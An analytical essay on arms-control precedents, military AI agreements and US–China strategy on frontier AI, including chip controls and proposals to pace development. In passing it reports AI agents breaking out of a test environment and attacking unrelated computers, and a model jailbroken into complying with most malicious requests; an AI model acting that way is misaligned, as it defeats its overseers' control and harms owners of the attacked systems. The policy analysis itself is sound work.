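The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but let countries make and store them. Several governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they had in effect promised only not to use them first. The United States began its own programme in 1943. After 25 years of work, the programme had just succeeded, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He extended the renunciation to toxins the following February. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over three years but continued defensive research.

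The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and keeping biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, to pursue a debunked story about biological weapons in Ukraine.

In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 staff. Its scientists engineered germs to resist antibiotics. Five of its factories could make either ordinary products or weapons, so satellite photographs of them would have revealed little.

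In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. Researchers later mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and said it was ten times larger than they had suspected.

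President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Moscow had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to biological sites. Russia would allow unlimited access to non-military sites at any time, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, but the three governments left access to military sites for working groups to settle. British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. There had been no other visits by 1999, when a minister listed them for the UK Parliament, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

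A wider attempt to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, this time because the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defensive research. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the convention still needs declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical weapons treaty, but do not expect them soon.

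### Why cheating gained the Soviet Union so little

Biological weapons are poorly suited to most military purposes. They take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. The Nixon administration called them unpredictable. The United States also had thousands of nuclear warheads, which already deterred an attack of any kind, so a biological arsenal would have added little. It might have made Americans less safe by showing poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

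The Soviet programme could not deter anyone while it stayed secret. It used up scientists and money, and it killed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk.

This outcome was partly lucky, because the two countries never fought each other. Defectors said that the Soviet military had planned to put smallpox and plague on long-range missiles, and the United States might have had no good defence against an engineered germ. But a war in which the Soviet Union fired such missiles would almost certainly also have been a nuclear war, and American biological weapons would not have made it much less terrible.

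The Soviet government did not follow the American example of restraint. Some Soviet scientists said later that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Nobody could inspect American laboratories either, so Nixon's announcement gave them little reason to think otherwise. A democracy that follows a norm on its own should therefore not count on its rival to do the same.

### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

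Missiles that can reach an enemy's cities in ten minutes are much more useful than biological weapons, and neither superpower would have given them up alone. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

The treaty had strict verification, meaning checks that each side was complying. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them and could visit sites at short notice. For 13 years each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The factory at Votkinsk in Russia was still making a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans used X-ray equipment to check the contents of canisters leaving the plant.

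The factory inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American intelligence officials later explained that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and at short range from a mobile one. Each test alone might have been legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles too. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly to counter China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

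If a country has a constant chance p of discovering a breach each year, it will wait an average of 1/p years to discover one. The wait is two years if p is 50 percent and twenty years if it is 5 percent. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. About half that time or less passed between Russia's first tests of the cruise missile, in the late 2000s, and the American accusation. Either delay would be tolerable if the cheater needed longer than that to gain an important advantage. Missiles take years to test, build and deploy in large numbers, so the United States had time to wait for good evidence.

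### Four ways to respond

When a rival rejects a weapons rule, a government can follow the rule anyway, follow it only if the rival does, adopt it first with other willing states, or abandon it. The best choice depends on how useful the weapon is, how easy a breach would be to detect, and whether following the rule makes the country safer regardless of what others do.

It makes sense for a state to follow a weapons norm that its rival breaks when the weapon adds little military advantage, as with biological weapons, or when using it would endanger the state's own side. Verification is then welcome but not essential, because the rival's cheating does not change the reasons for restraint.

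When a weapon is useful, the rival has to give it up as well. Such a bargain works only if each side can detect the other's breaches in time, as the missile treaty showed. A threat of retaliation can sometimes replace inspections. The use of poison gas, for example, is hard to hide. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of it but did not use it on the battlefield against each other, partly because each expected the other to reply in kind.

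Governments that want a ban can also begin without the countries that refuse. They did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, recommends the same route in *Killer Robots* (2021). The landmine treaty reduced the trade in mines and made them disreputable even in some countries that never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia, which had not joined, invaded Ukraine. They wanted mines to defend their borders. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. A ban among willing states is therefore most secure when its members do not expect to fight a country outside it.

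Dropping a norm is reasonable if the weapon could decide a war, the rival is already using it and restraint brings no separate benefit. Before 1941, the United States agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting their crews to safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A submarine that surfaced to warn a ship could easily be sunk, and Japan depended on imports by sea. The campaign did enormous damage to the Japanese economy but also killed many civilian sailors whom the old rule would have protected.

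### What governments have agreed on military AI

Governments have made several promises about military AI since 2023, none of them legally binding.

| Agreement or vote | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | General call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Testing, oversight and compliance with law | Led it | Did not endorse |
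| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | Twenty principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed | Agreed |
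| Geneva conference, 2026 | Two years of work on autonomous weapons | Did not block | Did not block |

Under the American-led political declaration of 2023, governments should test military AI throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it. Neither the declaration nor the Pentagon's policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, bans autonomous weapons. An early version of the declaration also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed that passage before other governments endorsed it.

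REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. More than 50 states endorsed the outcome of the first and more than 60 that of the second, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Support fell at the third, held in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories later grew to 45, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). It includes Ukraine, even though Ukraine is fighting a war with drones, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

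The 2026 text was modest. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Governments would share information on how they oversee these weapons "where consistent with national security", so they could choose to share nothing. The two leading AI powers still declined to join, which suggests a loss of interest in the process more than a fear of its obligations. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe both countries as increasingly detached from the process. A Beijing Daily reporter quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributed the American refusal to Washington's strategic interests, while a Chinese delegate told the summit that China would keep working with all countries on governing military AI.

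When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They announced no way to verify this, but each country has a strong reason to keep the promise even if the other breaks it, because a government that let software respond to a missile warning would risk its own destruction if the warning were false. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

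Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's vaguer account quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

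Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Invading an island would surely count, but a drone attack on one lorry might not. Both armies could then deploy thousands of drones that choose their own targets and still claim to be keeping the agreement.

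### Who has refused binding rules

Talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for preventing negotiations in 2021. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but it won little support. China was among 40 countries calling for new international law, but it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. Like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a ban on use alone would let every army keep the weapons ready in case another used them first.

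Votes at the UN General Assembly show where governments stand on autonomous weapons, though they cannot create a treaty by themselves. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution expressing concern about these weapons by 164 votes to 5. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States supported it. A further resolution passed by 166 to 3 in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with the United States joining Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposition.

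At the same session, the General Assembly also adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain, France and the United States had already said publicly that humans would stay in control of their nuclear weapons, but they voted against the resolution, as did Russia and North Korea. The three Western states may have objected more to its call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons than to the limit on AI. Still, they missed a chance to turn their national promises into a wider norm.

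Three years of expert talks ended in September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch (2026) called "significantly watered down", although a record 76 states by then wanted to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva open negotiations in November. The conference did not, and on 21 November it instead asked government experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

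Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend the talks a significant achievement, while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The advance is modest because the experts were already developing elements of an instrument under their previous mandate. Any one of the convention's 128 members can still block the result.

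As the conference was ending, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate (ICRC, 2026). It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and limits on the rest. It also reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee vote in October. Those states could write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did. Such a treaty would probably attract many countries that have no autonomous weapons but few that make them.

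Opponents of binding rules include both democracies and autocracies. The United States, Israel, India and Russia all have large military programmes and enemies they may have to fight. Austria and New Zealand would give up much less by supporting a ban. Many democracies voted for the resolutions that the United States opposed, which makes it hard for American officials to blame the lack of rules on authoritarian rivals.

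### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator to choose a target or chooses one itself. An army could show inspectors one version of the software and install another the next day. It would also have good reason to keep its code secret, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise a tank to fool it.

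A breach can also spread quickly. If an army already has 100,000 drones with cameras and suitable computers, a software update could turn all of them into autonomous weapons overnight. A treaty partner with a 50 percent chance of noticing within a year would be far too slow. Such a breach is also harder to detect than the training of a frontier model, because a drone's computer fits in one hand, while training requires a large data centre that a satellite can photograph.

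Evidence of a breach will often be ambiguous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has secretly deployed autonomous weapons. It then finds a wrecked drone without a radio. The chance of such a find is 90 percent if the rival is cheating and 20 percent if it is not. The probability that the rival is cheating therefore rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or about 53 percent. If the government then dropped its own limits, there would be a 47 percent chance that it was abandoning a rule its rival was still keeping.

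It may be more practical to check how armies use their weapons than to inspect the weapons' software. An army could record who approved each attack, when, and what the operator saw. It would keep these records secret but send a neutral body a short code computed from them each day. The code would not reveal the contents, and any later change to the records would produce a different code. If a drone hit a block of flats, the army could disclose the records of that attack, and the neutral body could confirm that nobody had altered them.

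These records would prove that someone had pressed a button, but not that the person had looked carefully. An army could also leave an attack out of the records, although investigators could check them against wreckage and witnesses' reports. The system would work best for governments that want to prove their innocence. Russia would be unlikely to open its records of the attack on Zaporizhzhia, where investigators learned how the drones worked by taking them apart.

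Some physical limits are easier to verify. Governments could agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, such as the waters near another country's nuclear submarines, or require drones above a certain size to carry a radio link. They could also publish how they test new weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires many of them to review whether new weapons are legal. These measures would not reveal every hidden program, but they would make the most dangerous breaches harder to disguise as accidents.

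### Human control without reciprocity

A democracy has reasons to keep people in charge of attacks even if it cannot tell what its rival is doing. Software that chooses its own targets makes mistakes that waste weapons as well as lives. Suppose an area contains 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, and a drone's software recognises 90 percent of the military vehicles but mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for military. It will select 18 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so more than half of the drones will hit civilian vehicles. If an operator who checks the video rejects 18 of the civilian vehicles and mistakenly rejects one of the military ones, the army will attack 17 military vehicles and two civilian ones.

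Better software will reduce the errors, and in time it may make fewer of them than a tired operator. But unlike operators, who make different mistakes, every copy of a program has the same flaws, so an enemy who found a way to make one drone attack its own side could do the same to thousands.

The operator also needs enough time and information to disagree with the system. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The battery crews could have overruled the system but had learned to trust it. A rule that requires an operator to click within two seconds would slow an army down while providing little of the benefit of human control.

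The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians, even when the enemy does neither. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a country suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Russian attacks on Ukrainian civilians therefore do not entitle Ukraine to attack Russian civilians. These laws do not require a human to choose each target, but a commander who sends out a weapon without knowing what it will attack will find it hard to obey them.

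The case for keeping human control when a rival does not is weakest for defences against incoming missiles, such as those on warships, which have fired automatically for decades. These systems usually protect a small area, so the risk to civilians is lower, though the Patriot accidents show it is not zero. A democracy that gave up such defences while its rival kept them would lose ships and gain little safety.

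Jamming creates a harder problem, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator must either select a target without human input or abandon the attack. Operators can avoid much of this problem by picking the target before the link fails and leaving the software only to follow it, as with most Ukrainian AI-guided drones. An army that requires this will still miss some targets that a fully autonomous drone would have found. How many misses it will accept depends on how the war is going, and a country close to defeat may accept none. A narrower rule, banning only machines that select and attack people on their own, would be easier to keep under such pressure than a ban on all autonomy.

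Human control also protects a democracy from its own leaders, since a president who ordered a drone army to fire on protesters would need thousands of operators to obey. A dictator might see that as a defect, but it gives a democracy a reason to keep its operators even if every foreign army has replaced theirs.

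## Keeping a lead over China or slowing down together

A democracy can keep people in charge of its weapons whatever China does, partly because this protects its own citizens. Slowing its development of frontier models unilaterally is riskier, because a rival that carried on might overtake it. Democracies could first build a lead large enough to set the terms, or try to get China to slow down with them. Dario Amodei has argued for a lead since 2024, and in September 2026 he began arguing for slowing down as well.

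### The entente strategy

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to compete with a stronger opponent.

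Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also shows a risk, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada and the United States had helped it build for peaceful purposes.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies the strategy to the next two years. In the company's preferred scenario, the US government stops chip smuggling, closes Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. In the other scenario, the government does none of this. Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones, and China gains more from them because its industry and army adopt them faster.

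Anthropic's best example of the benefit of a lead over China is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Chinese hackers might have found those flaws before anyone fixed them.

The company describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finishing line. This is a problem for a coalition that plans to lead first and negotiate later. It has to decide when its lead is big enough, and in a contest without an end it can always find a reason to wait for a bigger one.

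Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and government help for exports of American AI would bring it customers. Its figures may be right, but it chose them to support those policies.

### How chip controls work

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US government to sell the most advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its score, which is the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to stay under the limit, but its fast memory still made it good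 at running trained models.

The controls also cover chips made outside the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips using American software and equipment, and the US government claims authority over products made that way. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of some chipmaking machines that their companies sell.

The US government can change its export terms quickly. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Six months later the Commerce Department applied export law to American models, ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. The law can treat giving controlled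 technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains.

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening chip controls on China while cutting off close allies (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Some of those allies were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. The order also damaged the entente strategy, which depends on allies believing they will share the benefits.

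Chinese companies get round the chip controls mainly by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that is about 67,000 chips, four times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Renting is possible because the controls cover sales of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asia.

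Domestic chips have helped China less. An analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Huawei is only one Chinese company and Nvidia sells worldwide, so this is a poor measure of each country's computing power. Another study estimates the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens the controls. The Forethought paper *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates it at 9 to 1.

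### How much the controls slow China

A lead in compute implies a rough lead in time. If each country's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grew tenfold a year, a country with 11 times as much would be about 12 months ahead. With fourfold growth, it would be about 21 months ahead. These growth rates are invented, but the resulting leads are roughly what Anthropic hopes for.

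The actual lead is shorter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind. If the estimate is right, following American laboratories cuts the gap by about half.

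Anthropic attributes the short lead over China to distillation and loopholes in the controls. This explanation fits almost any result, because weak Chinese models can be taken as evidence that the controls work and strong ones as evidence that they are too loose. A fairer test would be to close one loophole, such as the use of rented data centres, and see whether the Chinese lag grew over the following year.

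Executives of Chinese laboratories say that a chip shortage is holding them back. This is useful evidence, although companies that want permission to buy more chips have reason to stress how badly they need them. Critics of the export controls fear that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. That is true, but the controls have removed Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market.

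### Objections to seeking a lead

A growing American lead, like a single national project, might provoke China into sabotage or a move against Taiwan. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, whose response then seems to confirm the first country's fears.

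Anthropic replies that a close race is dangerous too, because companies under pressure release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to make them wait. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

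Both dangers are real, and China's reaction will depend partly on the purpose of the lead. China has less to fear if American laboratories use a one-year lead for testing than if they present it as a route to military superiority, as Amodei's 2024 essay did.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development in order to win limits on both countries. The threat works only if the United States is willing to withdraw it. The United States would therefore treat chip controls as a concession it could offer, whereas Amodei wants to keep them throughout the negotiations.

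Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made a more basic objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He called the entente strategy a delusion because nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than humans, so the first country to build it would be the first to lose control of it. He wanted each government, out of self-interest, to set safety standards for its own companies and let them build only AI that people can control.

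A supporter of the strategy can answer that a lead provides time to solve this problem. A country 18 months ahead can spend a year on safety and still be first. But the leader has to stop and use that time, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany was no longer a competitor. It has also been harder to assume that American companies could control the systems they would be first to build since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

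In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri attacks the political use of the China argument. He argues that governments drop safety rules because they fear the rules will help a rival, and that this leaves everyone less safe. A technical lead lasts for months, but rebuilding the rules given up for it may take years. Trump has used the China argument to oppose a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Leavy agrees with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

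Amodei does not think fear of China rules out regulation. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed. Such tests reduce the lead over China less than they may seem to, because a laboratory can train its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one. Still, opponents of regulation have drawn some of their best arguments from his own warnings about Chinese AI.

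### The turn towards pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

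The signatories did not all agree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would allow researchers to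 make them much safer.

In the plan's first step, companies give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where competition law would prevent this. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Bauschard notes that in the second step, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

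The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon expressed support. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global governance. Beijing had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wants to keep the chip controls and widen the American lead over three to five years to allow more room to negotiate later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

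In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why an AI company should decide how fast AI develops, when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader.

In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Google had released four new models since mid-October. A company that slows down alone may therefore affect who leads more than how fast AI develops overall.

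In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already keeps a newly trained frontier model out of most research on its successors for 14 days, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90. The rule would have the greatest effect when AI improves itself too fast for people to follow, which is the case that worries Amodei most. If a new model needs four months to help produce the next one, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from three a year to fewer than two. If the model needs only a week, the number would fall from 52 to fewer than four.

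Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but had not discussed how to control the officials who could stop it. The rules would also favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Unchecked officials are a familiar danger of central authority, though a fixed waiting period gives them less discretion than a power to approve each project.

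### Slowing down alone

ChinaTalk and Parrack both argue that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement, partly because China depends on American progress. If American companies kept their new models private for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have older models to learn from. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the gap between the two sides' best models might stay the same or even grow.

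A limit on compute would reduce the American lead by more. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory that gave up half its chips would fall back by under four months. If it grows fourfold, the laboratory would fall back by six months, which would erase nearly all of the present lead if China lost nothing. If American progress ran at half speed for a year while China carried on as before, a lead of 6.5 months would shrink to half a month. If China also slowed by a quarter because it had less to copy, the lead would still be 3.5 months.

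This is a good argument for slowing down somewhat, but not for stopping. A follower that catches up no longer benefits from a leader, but it can still move ahead on its own. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls failed. Either would reduce the advantage that makes a unilateral slowdown feasible, so even people who want to slow down have a reason to support chip controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists and supports three bills that Amodei backs for this purpose: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

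A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, treats the race as a game between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In this model, the laggard stops sprinting only if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and restricting its chips does not stop it. That seems too strong, because a laggard with few chips has less chance of overtaking and so less to gain from trying. But if Chinese leaders do not believe that advanced AI could escape control, they will see an American pause mainly as an opportunity.

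### What a joint slowdown would require

Amodei suggests that talks with China start with narrow agreements and move on to harder ones. The first column below is based on the two Indian newspapers' accounts of the essay.

| Agreement | What each side would need to know |
|---|---|
| No AI help with biological weapons | How the other side's models respond to dangerous requests |
| Safety tests before release | Whether laboratories ran the tests and reported the results honestly |
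| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How much of a laboratory's research AI is doing |
| A full pause | That nobody is training a frontier model anywhere |

Outsiders can check the first of these once a model is public. The third is much harder to check. Amodei's model for it is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War, but those talks limited missiles, which satellites could count. As The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

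To verify a full pause, inspectors would first have to find the large data centres, which they could do from satellite photographs, electricity use and records of chip sales. They would then have to check what the chips were doing. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is writing software for a protected area of the chip that would report only whether the chip is training a model. Amodo Design would rerun samples of a data centre's work and compare the results with its records.

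Rerunning samples could be very effective at a site that inspectors know about. Suppose a data centre divides its records into 100,000 equal pieces, a secret training run takes up 500 of them, and inspectors rerun 1 percent of the pieces at random. They would have a more than 99 percent chance of testing at least one piece of the secret run, but no chance if the run took place in a data centre they didn't know about. Smuggled chips are the most likely to end up in such a place, so better enforcement of export controls would also make a joint slowdown easier to check.

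Researchers at RAND think verification would need at least six layers, including interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying. Each could catch some of the cheating that the others missed. But China distrusts American-designed devices. In 2025 it rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. The two countries would probably have to design verification devices together, or let each side take apart a random sample of them.

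Embedded evaluators would raise a similar problem. An American evaluator in a Chinese laboratory would see its best methods, and Beijing would assume the evaluator was a spy. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and publish their findings. But The New Indian Express already doubts the independence of evaluators who work in American laboratories at the companies' invitation, and China would have more reason to doubt it.

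### Rival institutions

The two countries also compete over where AI rules should come from. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. Chinese officials offer poorer states training, shared technology and an equal voice. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI.

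The State Department launched Pax Silica, the US-led alternative, in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and finance for AI among trusted partners. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. Pax Silica is more a coalition of suppliers than of democracies, since Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies that can contribute money and energy.

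A country with no chip factories, minerals or large investment funds has little to offer such a coalition, and may find China's proposal more attractive. The New Indian Express points out that every measure Amodei proposes to slow China would also slow other countries, including India.

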